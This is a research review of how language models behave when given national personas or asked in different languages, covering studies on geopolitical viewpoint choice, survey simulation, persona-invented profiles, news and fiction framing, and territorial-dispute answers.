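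The Chinese patriot persona's answers about disputes that did not involve China are more revealing, because the models could not simply choose a Chinese viewpoint. By default, GPT-4o-mini took the American side against Britain in 9 of 11 events. As a Chinese patriot, it rejected both sides in 6 of the 11. On 25 Soviet-American events, its support for the Soviet view rose from 16 to 48 per cent. It seems to have inferred an attitude that the prompt did not state, roughly a distrust of the West. GigaChat-Max showed little of this attitude. Its answers hardly changed on British-American and Soviet-American events, although it favoured the Soviet view more on British-Soviet ones.

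It is unclear whether GPT-4o-mini inferred the right attitude, because nobody asked Chinese historians or citizens the same questions. From about 1960 Beijing was quarrelling with Moscow as well as Washington, and the dataset lists the end of the Cuban missile crisis as a dispute between China and the Soviet Union. A well-informed Chinese patriot might therefore have rejected both superpowers' accounts of many Cold War events, but GPT-4o-mini did so only 12 per cent of the time.

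### Following the name or the argument

A model could favour the American view because of the argument or because of the country's name. To separate the two, Salnikov and colleagues added a label after each viewpoint, such as "This is a position of China". They then swapped the labels but left the texts in place, so the defence of British free trade was labelled a position of China.

Even true labels changed some answers. GigaChat-Max chose the American view 14 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent, and called both views equally correct 62 per cent of the time. False labels made models reject both positions much more often. GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 7 per cent with true labels to 43 per cent with false ones, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 26 to 76 per cent. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models may have been confused, but they may also have been right to reject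 both positions, since it is misleading to attribute Britain's defence of the Opium War to China.

The remaining answers are hard to interpret because the researchers never say whether a "China" choice after the swap means the text that argues for China or the text labeled "China". The model returned a position number and the texts kept their places, so the simplest way of counting would go by the argument rather than the label, but that is a guess. With swapped labels, GigaChat-Max in its patriot role chose "China" every time. It either ignored the labels or, if choices were counted by label, endorsed the American argument in every trial because the prompt called it Chinese.

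With true country labels, GPT-4o-mini's Chinese patriot persona never chose the American argument, but with false labels it chose that argument in either 33 or 57 per cent of trials, depending on the reading. On both readings, changing the country label was sometimes enough to change which argument the persona chose.

Neutral texts make a cleaner test because a label cannot contradict them. *Geopolitical alignment* had four models without personas score two proposals, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, from 0 to 100, changing only the named supporter. GPT-5 gave the proposals an average of 80.5 when the United States backed them, 66.6 when China did and 63.2 when Russia did. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 85.0 with American backing and 36.2 with Russian backing. DeepSeek's scores barely differed. The experiment ran each combination of proposal and supporter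 only ten times, but the gaps in the other three models were far larger than chance would explain.

Some of this suspicion may be sensible, since a government could reasonably hesitate to share cyber reports with a rival. It is still a problem for a persona test. If the word "China" makes a model's answers less trusting, a Chinese persona prompt has to offset that effect before the answers can sound like those of someone who takes Chinese good faith for granted.

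### Personas that rate other countries

In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024) gave four models 193 national personas and asked questions such as "Which nation comes to your mind when you hear 'brutal and sluggish'?" With an American persona, GPT-4o answered Russia. The questions used 316 positive and 200 negative descriptions, for a total of about 100,000 combinations of persona and description. The version published in 2025 added a fifth model and reached the same main conclusions.

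The personas mostly changed which countries the models named. Eastern European personas named an Eastern European country in about 45 per cent of their answers, while the region's share across all personas was 9 to 11 per cent in the four models. The British persona named the United Kingdom 18 per cent of the time.

Nationality had less influence on which countries the personas favoured. They treated their own region somewhat more favourably, but every model still associated Western countries with positive descriptions more often than Eastern European ones. When a model named a Western country, the description was positive in 53 to 63 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 44 per cent for Eastern European countries. Individual rivalries did appear, with the American persona most negative about Russia, the Russian persona about Ukraine and the Indian persona about Pakistan. The personas' choices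 reflect plausible national friendships and rivalries, but this falls short of national framing because the choices give no reasons for the hostility.

Kamruzzaman and Kim then asked the models real survey questions, 100 times for each persona, and compared the answers with Pew and Gallup polls. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o.

| Opinion | Favourable among real people (%) | Favourable among GPT-4o's answers (%) |
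|---|---|---|
| Poles on the United States | 93 | 100 |
| French people on the United States | 52 | 100 |
| Hungarians on the United States | 44 | 100 |
| Americans on Canada | 88 | 100 |
| Americans on Mexico | 59 | 100 |
| Americans on Iraq | 17 | 1.5 |
| Americans on Russia | 9 | 0 |

When given an American persona, GPT-4o put the countries in roughly the same order as the Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The other models scored between 0.80 and 0.86. But the average gap between model and poll was 18 percentage points, because for almost every country the models gave the majority's answer every time. A model might have learned that 59 per cent of Americans like Mexico and still answer "mostly favourable" every time, if it always gives the likeliest answer. Asking it to estimate the percentage would test this more directly.

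For other nations' views of the United States, the correlation between personas and their real counterparts ranged from −0.06 for GPT-4o to 0.68 for Llama 3.1. Eight of Llama's ten personas were 100 per cent favourable, so its correlation comes entirely from the other two, the Hungarian and French personas. These scored lower, and their real counterparts are also the least favourable of the ten nations.

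The results also depended heavily on the form of the question. Asked directly, the models' Canadian personas approved of the United States 99.9 per cent of the time on average. In the task with descriptions, only 32 per cent of their mentions of the United States were positive. The poll figure fell between the two, with 57 per cent of Canadians holding a favourable opinion.

### Newer models in simulated surveys

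The models in both of these studies are now old. No 2026 study repeats either design exactly, but several test newer models on many countries using fixed answer options. Their results conflict on whether models exaggerate or shrink national differences.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, show that both can happen with the same model. They created 300 simulated respondents per country and gave them items from the World Values Survey, for six countries, and a personality test, for three. For each item they measured how far each country's distribution of answers lay from the average of all the countries, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and then compared the simulated countries with the real ones:

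preservation = average divergence among simulated countries / average divergence among real countries

A value of 100 per cent means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones do. Personas described only as born and living in a country scored between 184 and 501 per cent. Personas with a long list of personal traits scored between 14 and 59 per cent. All four models were open and fairly small (the largest was Qwen3.5-27B), so the exact figures may not hold for the leading systems.

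The method probably caused some of the flattening. Chae and colleagues drew the personal traits for every country from the same list, so a simulated Kenyan and a simulated German had the same kinds of hobbies and beliefs. Yet on most measures these detailed personas came closest to the real answers within each country. A researcher who checked only accuracy within each country would have picked the method that erased most of the difference between countries. The preservation score also measures only the size of that difference, so it would not change if Kenya and Germany swapped answers.

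Models that estimate a country's average opinion without adopting a persona also tend to make countries too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to predict how survey participants in 90 societies would rate everyday behaviour. Every model predicted less variation between societies than the survey had found. This is compatible with one-line personas exaggerating differences between countries. A persona that must pick a single answer tends to pick its country's typical one, so a modest lead for that answer becomes unanimity. A model estimating an average can give a cautious figure near the middle.

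*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) also suggests that models rely on a typical national. It compares models with real respondents on 42 items from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. The personas' answers reflected assumptions about the country more than the attitudes of the individual the model was supposed to play.

The effect of a nationality is also less predictable when the prompt includes no instruction on how to use it. *Poli-Bias* (2026) assigned the nationality to the user rather than the model. This changed how six recent models responded to questions about international conflicts, but rarely tilted them consistently towards the user's country. Qwen3.5-397B moved towards the user's side in 21 per cent of comparisons and away from it in 9 per cent. For MiniMax-M2.7 the figures were 33 and 23 per cent. Adding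 a neutral persona changed the responses by a similar amount, so much of the effect may come from changing the prompt at all. The patriot prompt worked so well partly because its second sentence specified which perspective to take.

### What models assume about Palestinians and Israelis

A short persona leaves the model to invent the person's other details. *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts* (Aizaz and Nguyen, 2026) examined the details that five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invent for Palestinians and Israelis. The models did not speak as members of either group, but played a UN peacekeeper, a journalist, a traveller, a local resident or a world leader. In that role, they completed a description of a Palestinian or Israeli they had recently met, including the person's age, home town, job, social class and appearance.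 Each model answered 640 prompts, some of which mentioned the war in Gaza.

The models made nearly all Israelis middle class, with or without the war. They split Palestinians between the lower and middle classes, and for most models the war moved the majority into the lower class. In wartime, the models made Palestinians scavengers, water carriers and paramedics, while Israelis remained software engineers and designers. The difference was especially stark for children. Street vendors and water carriers made up 42.5 per cent of Gemini's answers about Palestinian children, while the most common occupation for an Israeli child was student.

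As Aizaz and Nguyen point out, some of this reflects the war, which has forced many children in Gaza out of school. They do not define what an accurate profile would be, so their results do not show how wrong the models are. The lack of variety in the profiles is harder to defend, because Israel also has poor people and the war disrupted many Israelis' lives.

These assumptions could affect framing. If a model given the persona "a Palestinian journalist" makes that person destitute, its article may dwell on hardship for that reason and not because Palestinian newspapers do. This is conjecture, since none of the five models wrote an article.

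Telling the models to avoid harmful assumptions had uneven effects. The share of men in GPT-4.1's output fell from 76 to 45 per cent, and several models portrayed more people as students, but Palestinians in wartime were still shown collecting water and scrap. The models' explanations used many more words about bias and fairness, even where the differences in class and work remained. This is a reason not to rely on the explanations that models gave with their choices in Salnikov and colleagues' study.

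The role the model played made little difference to how it portrayed either group. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a similar result in a very different task, where models led fictionalised states through simulated nuclear crises. Each model played both sides and kept its characteristic behaviour on both. A researcher who gave the Russian role to one model and the American role to another could therefore mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the countries.

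### How far to trust a forced answer

A model that has to choose between two countries will name one even if it has no stable preference. Bladon and Bent, who asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably, checked for this by also asking which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours France should name France the first time and the other country the second. They also reversed the order of the countries and averaged the results. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios produced the expected reversal in at least 70 per cent of the combinations of model and language. With a threshold of 50 per cent, 75 scenarios passed and the main effects kept their direction, so the preferences were real but often weak enough to be overridden by the wording of the question or the order of the countries.

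They also checked how likely the models were to give a permitted answer. Before post-training, Mistral 7B gave the two permitted answers, "A" and "B", a combined probability of 0.0004. The ratio between them would still yield a preference, but it would describe only a tiny fraction of the model's likely responses.

Making a model choose between two accounts can also hide that it accepts both. When Salnikov and colleagues presented each viewpoint alone, Llama 4 Maverick judged 81 per cent of the Chinese viewpoints and 86 per cent of the American ones correct. GPT-4o-mini accepted 27 per cent of the Chinese viewpoints and 64 per cent of the American ones. Both models lean towards the United States, Llama by 5 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini by 37. These figures cover each country's disputes with all the other countries, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for the 14 events.

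Forced choice is still a good way to test whether a model can recognise a national framing, provided the model can't easily tell the options apart by the names in them. A researcher could take real Russian and American headlines, replace the countries' names, and add an invented headline full of stock phrases about hegemony to see whether the model prefers this caricature to the real headlines.

A persona's choices are a much less reliable guide to its prose. When the models in *Geopolitical alignment* had to add a short justification to their scores, DeepSeek's average for Russian-backed proposals fell from 81.0 to 47.8, and for Chinese-backed proposals from 84.8 to 61.5. Its scores for American-backed and European-backed proposals fell by only about 10 points. Gemini instead became less harsh towards both Russia and China. If a short justification can change scores this much, writing an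 800-word article might change a model's judgement further.

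## Experiments in which the persona writes

Writing an article is a harder test than choosing between finished accounts, because the model has to produce the argument itself, find facts to support it and leave others out. Few free-text experiments use national personas, and even fewer use news.

### Survivors, officials and onlookers

Lamia and colleagues had GPT-4o retell each of 197 events from 2000 to 2025 in two voices. A "directly affected" persona had been present at the event, suffered from it or controlled it. An "indirectly affected" persona followed it from further away, as a campaigner, analyst or official. For a gold mine collapse that killed 40 people in Afghanistan in 2019, GPT-4o wrote one account as a survivor and the other as a government official.

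Classifiers distinguished the persona texts from GPT-4o's default accounts with 92.3 per cent accuracy for the directly affected personas and 94.9 per cent for the others. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so these figures are weak evidence that the second group was easier to distinguish. High accuracy is unsurprising because only the persona prompt asked the model to speak as somebody, so classifiers would be able to identify many of the texts by the words "I" and "we".

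On the exaggeration scale from CoMPosT, the method for detecting caricature, the directly affected personas averaged 0.458 and the others 0.384. Lamia and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o exaggerates people at the centre of an event more. The scale may not support this, because it compares each text with what the model writes when given the persona but no event. A "survivor of the mine collapse" will talk about a mine collapse with or without the event, so the two texts will be similar and the score will be high. An "Afghan government official" without an event could talk about anything. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much each persona's name reveals about the event.

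The paired accounts rarely contradicted each other. The software's estimated probability of contradiction averaged 0.070, though individual events ranged from almost 0 to 0.83. Lamia and colleagues report that the average is significantly above zero, but a probability can't be negative, so that result was nearly certain in advance. A more useful baseline would have been the contradiction between two accounts by the same persona, but GPT-4o wrote only one account for each.

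Some of the high scores reflect real differences in framing. In 2003 Governor George Ryan of Illinois commuted the death sentences of 167 prisoners. Writing as a victim's relative, GPT-4o said that "justice was erased", and as a criminal justice advocate it praised "a historic act of moral courage". Neither account disputes what Ryan did, so the software can evidently detect opposed moral judgements as well as opposed facts, at least when the texts state them this bluntly. The amount of contradiction also depended on the model. GPT-4o's personas disagreed the least, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accounts averaged 0.166 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 0.123.

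Lamia and colleagues also counted passive sentences, which can leave out who acted. Directly affected personas used slightly more on average, though for many events they used fewer. One of the largest differences was in writing about North Korea's missile test of February 2017. The North Korean military official wrote that the launch "was carried out with precision" and called it a sovereign right. The UN diplomat wrote, in active sentences, that the test "destabilizes regional security and violates international resolutions".

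This pair looks like national framing, since the official treats foreign provocation as the problem and the diplomat treats the missile as the problem. But an official from almost any country might claim a sovereign right to test weapons, so the job may explain the framing as much as the nationality does. Lamia and colleagues defined each persona by its role in an event, and only some roles include a nationality. They also had no human responses for comparison, so their experiment shows that GPT-4o's personas differ, but not whether real survivors and officials differ in the same way.

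### The New York Times on China

Unlike an invented role, a newspaper has an archive of human writing to compare a model's output with. *From Style to Cultural Calibration* uses the *New York Times*'s coverage of China from 2020 to 2024. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote articles to match the real ones, and the paper compares the two sets at several layers of the newspaper's voice.

Without special prompting, the generated articles differed between the newspaper's desks in the people, places and organisations they covered, as the real articles do. Prompting partly recovered the order of the desks by emotional tone, but the foreign desk's level of tone stayed wrong whatever the prompt. When read manually, the generated articles had a plausible journalistic form but fewer reported details, less tension in the story and weaker criticism of politics.

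This result matters for national personas because readers would look for an American newspaper's framing of China in the tone of its foreign desk. It is also discouraging because the *New York Times* should be an easy case. The paper publishes in English and is among the most discussed newspapers in the world, so models have had ample opportunity to learn its tone. If prompting cannot recover that tone, there is little reason to assume it will recover the tone of *Izvestia*.

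However, part of the flattening may come from missing information. A correspondent who has spent a week in Xinjiang can describe a particular checkpoint and a nervous shopkeeper, but a model without the correspondent's notes has to invent such details or leave them out. This explains the lack of detail better than it explains the wrong tone. A fairer test would give the model the notes and see whether its writing became more critical.

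*DACTYL* (2025), a collection of machine-written texts, contains many more imitations of this kind. Each model wrote 200 articles as a journalist at each of eight British and American outlets, using a real article as a guide to style. When Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote as *The Times* of London, it used the British spelling of "analyse". Researchers could remove such spelling differences and then code the articles for framing.

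### Russian and Ukrainian references

In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) paired neutral English statements about events in Ukraine with a Russian-oriented text and a Ukrainian-oriented one, taken from news outlets and Telegram channels. They then measured which text each model's output was closer to in meaning. To see how the outputs expressed a leaning, they also looked for five kinds of propaganda technique, including emotional manipulation and the choice of place names. Russian media, for instance, call the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut by its Soviet-era name, Artyomovsk.

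Each model had its own leaning and mixture of techniques, and both persisted when the prompt changed. Standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect either. This supports the concern about default output, because a newsroom that checks a model's facts could still adopt its leaning without noticing.

The study is weaker evidence about personas because its abstract mentions "several prompting contexts" without saying that any of them assigned a nationality. An explicit instruction to take Moscow's side might still change a leaning that persists across contexts, just as the Chinese patriot prompt reversed models' choices between rival viewpoints.

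In November 2024, Roman and colleagues examined how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude framed the war in Ukraine, reading the answers rather than scoring them with software (*“The architect of the invasion” vs. “a symbol of resilience”*, 2026). The answers mostly matched the emphasis, tone and moral judgements of American and European news organisations, presenting Russia as the aggressor and Ukraine as the victim. Prompts that specified a Russian or Ukrainian identity made this resemblance stronger.

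The shift toward Western framing is unsurprising for the Ukrainian identity, since Ukrainian and Western media largely agree about who attacked whom. But the model also sounded more like the BBC than it does by default when it played a Russian state journalist, so the Russian identity moved its writing away from Russian framing instead of reproducing it.

If the identity belonged to the user and not to the model, the chatbots might have produced this result by taking extra care to correct claims that a Russian would probably have heard on television. The chatbots also had difficulty putting Russian government propaganda in context, which suggests that they had not learned the Russian account well. All four have had successors since 2024, so the finding may not apply to current models.

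Roman and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the success of the patriot prompt. The difference may lie in the instructions, since a model given only an identity has to infer that it should change its account and then produce a new one.

### Political personas in an encyclopedia

*LLMPEDIA*, the encyclopedia that models write from memory, tests prompts that specify a perspective. Three personas wrote about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the American civil rights movement and, as a control, ancient Babylon. The left-leaning persona stresses structural inequality and marginalised people, the conservative persona stresses heritage and the continuity of institutions, and the neutral persona is scientific and cautious.

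Software counted words from 24 lists associated with different framings. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 37 of 648 comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction. On Dutch colonisation, the left-leaning persona used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 tokens than the conservative one, which wrote more about development. Factual precision changed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Neutral and control topics produced only 6 significant differences.

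The personas therefore changed the emphasis on topics where people disagree and mostly kept it the same for Babylon. A model that inserted colonial plunder into every subject would have changed its account of Babylon too. But the prompts supplied much of the framing, so the experiment comes closer to testing whether the model follows instructions than testing what it knows. The word lists are also crude, since they counted "kinship" and "rulers" as left-leaning in the article on the Malay people.

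The persona also affected which subjects got an article, which is the most useful part of the design for studying national framing. The encyclopedia grows from a few starting subjects, and each new article suggests others. A researcher could start a Russian and an American encyclopedia from the raid on Caracas and see whether the Russian one goes on to cover Iraq and the American one cocaine.

### One plot for every country

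In fiction, models change national details far more readily than plots. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country.

In the typical American story, a woman comes home to a small town after stressful years in the city. She learns that people are moving away or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives and she stays. In the Norwegian stories, a village girl meets forest spirits who warn that people and nature are out of balance, and she usually organises the community too. In one Ghanaian story, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until a festival teaches them the traditional dances. Some Indian protagonists leave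 their village to get an education, but many come back.

The stories have national scenery, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine. Romance is almost absent, and real conflicts appear only in sanitised form. The missing conflict is the most troubling of these findings for contested events. Plots in which the community gathers and reconciles resemble the two invented passages on Caracas near the start of this report, where both journalists recommend a return to diplomacy.

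The finding is also the opposite of what Wertsch described in Russia, where an account's plot made it Russian. GPT-4o-mini changed the names but used the same plot for every country. If it did the same with news, a reader who knew the country would recognise the local details but not the plot.

That condition is far from certain, because Rettberg and Wigers tested one small model with a vague request. "A potential Norwegian story" doesn't specify a teller, an audience or an event, so little in the prompt steered the model away from its usual plot. Their close readings also covered only some of the countries. People can write formulaic stories too. Rettberg and Wigers themselves point to Hallmark films, American television romances in which a character typically returns to a small town.

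In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured a similar pattern in five models. They asked the models for stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. They then used a classifier to predict each story's nationality. It scored 0.968 out of 1 on GPT-4o mini's stories, while random guessing would score 0.005.

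The researchers then ranked the words most closely associated with each country and gradually hid them. Once the top 11 per cent were hidden, the classifier did no better than guessing. Across the five models, the figure ranged from 9 to 17 per cent. The remaining text still contained stock phrases. Some stories for each of the 193 nationalities included "there lived a young boy named", followed by a name such as Timmy for America, Arjun for India or Liwei for China.

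The experiment doesn't quite prove that only those words indicated nationality. Bhatt and colleagues trained the classifier on complete stories and tested it on stories with those words hidden, so its failure shows that it had relied on them. A classifier trained on the altered stories might have found other clues, and the researchers acknowledge that some signal of nationality remained.

The evidence for a common plot is also weaker than the evidence for common phrases. GPT-4o mini's stories for different countries shared 1.6 per cent of their four-word sequences, rising to about 2.1 per cent when the national words were hidden. Two stories for the same country shared only 2.5 per cent, so the wording varied a good deal and nationality accounted for little of the variation.

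Anyone applying this method to news would first have to inspect the hidden words, since they might include accusations such as "abducted" as well as place names.

### How much of the real range personas cover

A model could give Russia its own storyline and still write the same Russian article every time. *The Chameleon's Limit* calls this loss of variety across a population "persona collapse". It tests eight models with 1,144 personas, each built from 26 traits such as age, country, politics and hobbies. The main comparison is with 2,058 Americans who completed a 44-item personality questionnaire.

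Each set of answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions. Around every real person, the method draws a sphere that reaches as far as that person's k-th nearest real neighbour, where k is a fixed number. The sphere is small where many people give similar answers and large where few do. Then

coverage = real people with at least one simulated person inside their sphere / all real people

A score of 1 means that every real person has a simulated counterpart nearby. The eight models scored between 0.06 and 0.80. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to raise the scores. The scores may have fallen short of 1 partly because the researchers built the personas by combining traits from a worldwide list, then compared them with Americans.

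The measure would suit news because it would show when a model leaves out a country's minority views. In an invented example, 70 of 100 real Russian articles on the raid take the foreign ministry's position, 20 express concern about the price of oil, and 10, by journalists in exile, welcome Maduro's fall. If all the model's articles resemble the first group, coverage will be about 0.7 whether it writes 50 articles or 5,000.

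Models that followed their personas more closely had a different problem. The prompt assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of traits such as extraversion. In the models that followed these levels most closely, with a rank correlation above 0.9, the gap between the high and low groups was too large, at 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations.

*The Chameleon's Limit* contrasts these gaps with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between real groups. That comparison is too harsh, because real demographic groups are not sorted by traits such as extraversion. Comparing the top and bottom thirds of people on a normally distributed trait would give a gap of about 4, but the models' gaps were well above even that.

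A researcher who keeps strengthening a nationality prompt until every reader recognises the Russian persona could also get a caricature. Looser adherence to the persona doesn't solve the problem. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, followed its assigned traits the least and had small gaps between groups, but it also had the lowest coverage of all the models.

When the eight models wrote free-form introductions of themselves, they mentioned their gender in 89 per cent of cases, their country in 86 per cent and their social class in only 23 per cent. None of them was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the leading systems may behave differently.

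### Choosing a better set of personas

A carefully chosen set of personas might produce a wider range of answers than a single persona. Moon, Cho and colleagues tested this in *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, on creative tasks such as listing unusual uses for a tin can. Their most successful method repeatedly rewrote personas to make them less like the others. The resulting set made answers 78.8 per cent more diverse than using no persona, and nearly all the answers remained valid. On a collection of open-ended questions, it nearly doubled the distance between answers compared with randomly chosen personas.

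So the sameness in a model's default output comes at least partly from how people prompt it. But this method gets its variety from unusual personas. Moon and colleagues also measured what share of a pool of candidate personas had a close match in each chosen set. A set chosen to represent the pool covered about 90 per cent of it, a random set covered 59 per cent, and the rewritten set covered 0.2 per cent.

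Eccentric personas help when the task is to list uses for a tin can. Russian personas such as a monarchist poet and a retired cosmonaut would write varied articles, but the articles would not be much like those in Moscow newspapers. Editors who want the real range of Russian opinion would need a representative set of personas, which may give them less variety than the most diverse set would.

More detailed personas may not help much either. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, gave models 100 creative-writing prompts under 100 personas. Some personas were short, such as "a PR manager", and others added a clause about the manager's expertise. Personas increased the variety of DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary and grammar, but its answers scored 0.58 for similarity in meaning with or without them.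 The longer personas increased variety little more than the short ones did.

Kambhatla and colleagues also found that the long and short versions of a persona produced more similar answers when the writing prompt was longer. They conclude that detailed instructions override the persona, but both versions still included a persona, so the comparison shows only that the longer persona's extra detail mattered less. If they are right, personas are poorly suited to news writing, because the prompt has to include the facts of the event and each fact makes it longer.

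### Facts that a model knows but omits

A model may have learned the Russian account of an event even if its article has no Russian framing, judging by *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026). The study covered nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's border with Southeast Asia, such as the people called Hani in China and Akha in Thailand. Sun, Chen and Jiang asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 yes-or-no questions about ties across the border and, separately, asked for open-ended accounts of the same subjects. In answer to a yes-or-no question, a model confirmed that the Hani and Akha share a culture, but it denied any connection across the border in its open-ended account of that culture.

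Each account received a score from 4 to 12, based on instructions for coders, for how well it presented the community as one that crosses borders. A language model did most of the scoring, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of nine people who knew the communities. Accounts averaged 8.50 when the model had confirmed the relevant fact and 8.35 when it had not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, also showed no connection between confirming the fact and the account's score.

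Models reduced a community to a single country in anywhere from 10.1 per cent of answers (GPT-5.1 in English) to 62.6 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese). So the omission depends on the model and the setting and is not a fixed limit of the technology.

The yes-or-no questions may overstate what the models know. They were about ties that exist, so a model inclined to say yes would have passed many of them without knowing much about the Akha. That would weaken the link between passing the question and writing a good account. Sun and colleagues found that the order of the answer labels hardly mattered, but this doesn't rule out a tendency to say yes.

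Their experiment did not use personas, which make omissions harder to interpret. A neutral account of the Hani should mention the Akha, but a simulated Russian official's account of Caracas may be accurate because it leaves out the drug charges, as the published extracts from Nebenzia's speech did. A persona should leave out what its real counterpart leaves out. A researcher could ask the model about the drug charges and the UN Charter in separate conversations, then check which of the two each persona mentions in its article.

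### The missing experiment

A limited search in December 2026 found no study that has language models with national personas write free-form news articles and compares those articles with each country's press.

| Study | Identity in the prompt | What the model wrote | Human texts for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamia and colleagues | Roles in an event | Accounts of real events | None |
| *From Style to Cultural Calibration* | One American newspaper | News articles | That newspaper's articles |
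| Shabat and colleagues | Not specified as national | Texts on the war in Ukraine | Russian and Ukrainian sources |
| Roman and colleagues | Russian or Ukrainian | Chatbot answers on the war | American and European news framing |
| Rettberg and Wigers | A nationality for the story | Fiction | None |
| Bhatt and colleagues | A nationality for the reader | Children's stories | None |

The search may have missed a complete test, because work in this area appears under many names. For example, *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026) simulates how news organisations around the world influence one another's agendas. It studies which topics spread between them, a question related to framing.

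Without the full experiment, the largest body of evidence that different personas produce similar writing comes from fiction, and it applies only in part to news. Training data will include many thousands of examples of the established Russian account of the war in Ukraine, but a children's story about honesty has no established Russian version for the model to imitate. A news prompt also specifies the event, so the model can't replace a bombing with a village festival. For both reasons, news written under different national personas should differ more in substance than the fictional stories do.

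Other evidence suggests sameness in news as well. The imitation *New York Times* articles were somewhat less critical than the originals, and the chatbots in Roman and colleagues' study kept a Western framing under a Russian identity. Both results concern real political subjects, and they fit the pattern in the stories, where the model supplied the expected names and settings but softened the conflict. Neither study covers more than a few models, and much of the work on fiction used GPT-4o-mini or older systems. It is reasonable to expect national personas to change vocabulary more than judgement, but how much more is unknown for news.

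The articles needed for the missing experiment are available from Li and colleagues' case study of Russian and Ukrainian state media, which includes 31,000 articles in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian. These two sets overlap substantially in topic, but the study's English-language articles are less suitable because Russia's cover international news broadly while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. A researcher could pick events that appear in both the Russian-language and Ukrainian-language sets, have the model write about each as a Russian and as a Ukrainian state journalist, and compare the results with the real articles.

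That would test only the two governments' accounts, not each country's press as a whole. To match the references, the Russian persona should also write in Russian and the Ukrainian persona in Ukrainian. But the language would then change along with the persona, and any difference between the articles could come from either.

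## Studies that change the language, the model or the training text

Several teams have dropped the persona and changed only the language of the question, to separate the effect of language from that of the persona. Others have put the same question to models from different countries, or trained a model on extra text to see how its answers change. Any national differences then appear without anyone asking the model for a national perspective. They would also affect far more people than differences produced by personas, because most users type questions in their own language and never assign a role.

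### Territorial disputes

This line of work began with *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023), which introduced BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which country a territory belongs to, and the model answers in English and in the language of each country that claims it. In the paper's opening example, a model assigned Ceuta, a Spanish city on the Moroccan coast, to Spain in Spanish and English, but to Morocco in Arabic.

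They measured the effect of language as

bias = (C − N) / N

where C is how often the model names the country in control when the question is in that country's language, and N is how often it does so in the rival claimants' languages. A score of zero means that the language makes no difference. They also tried two personas with GPT-4, a citizen of the country whose language the question used and a UN peacekeeper.

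| GPT-4's role | C (%) | N (%) | Bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 63.2 | 21.6 |
| Citizen | 80.6 | 60.3 | 33.8 |
| UN peacekeeper | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10.2 |

The citizen persona strengthened the effect of the language by only three or four points on each side. When GPT-4 answered as a citizen of a country that claimed a territory but did not control it, and in that country's language, it still assigned the territory to the rival about 60 per cent of the time, which few real nationalists would do. The prompt only told the model to begin its answer with "As a citizen of" the country, not to take the country's side. This may be why it worked less well than the Chinese patriot prompt of Salnikov and colleagues.

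The effects of language and persona also varied by dispute. Asked about Crimea without a persona, GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. Asked about Taiwan without a persona, it named the government in Taipei whether the question used the mainland's simplified characters or Taiwan's traditional ones. With either a citizen or a UN peacekeeper persona, it answered "People's Republic of China" to the simplified version.

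### One war in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to the war in Ukraine with much newer models: GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study uses ten pairs of statements. In one pair, the first statement gives NATO's expansion substantial responsibility for the war and the second gives it to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Other pairs cover sanctions, Western arms, Crimea and the terms of a fair peace. Each model rated its agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, with no persona, for a total of 3 × 112 × 20 × 10 = 67,200 scores. Then

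balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

on a scale from −100 to 100, where a negative number is a lean towards Ukraine. The combined balance was negative in every language.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese (simplified) | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

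Surprisingly, the answers in Russian were close to the world average. Chupilkin also gave each of 197 countries the average balance of its official languages, and the mean of those country scores was −47.9. Russian is only 3 points more favourable to Moscow than that mean, and less favourable than Mandarin. The gap of 25.5 points between Russian and Ukrainian therefore comes mostly from Ukrainian, which is far from all the other languages.

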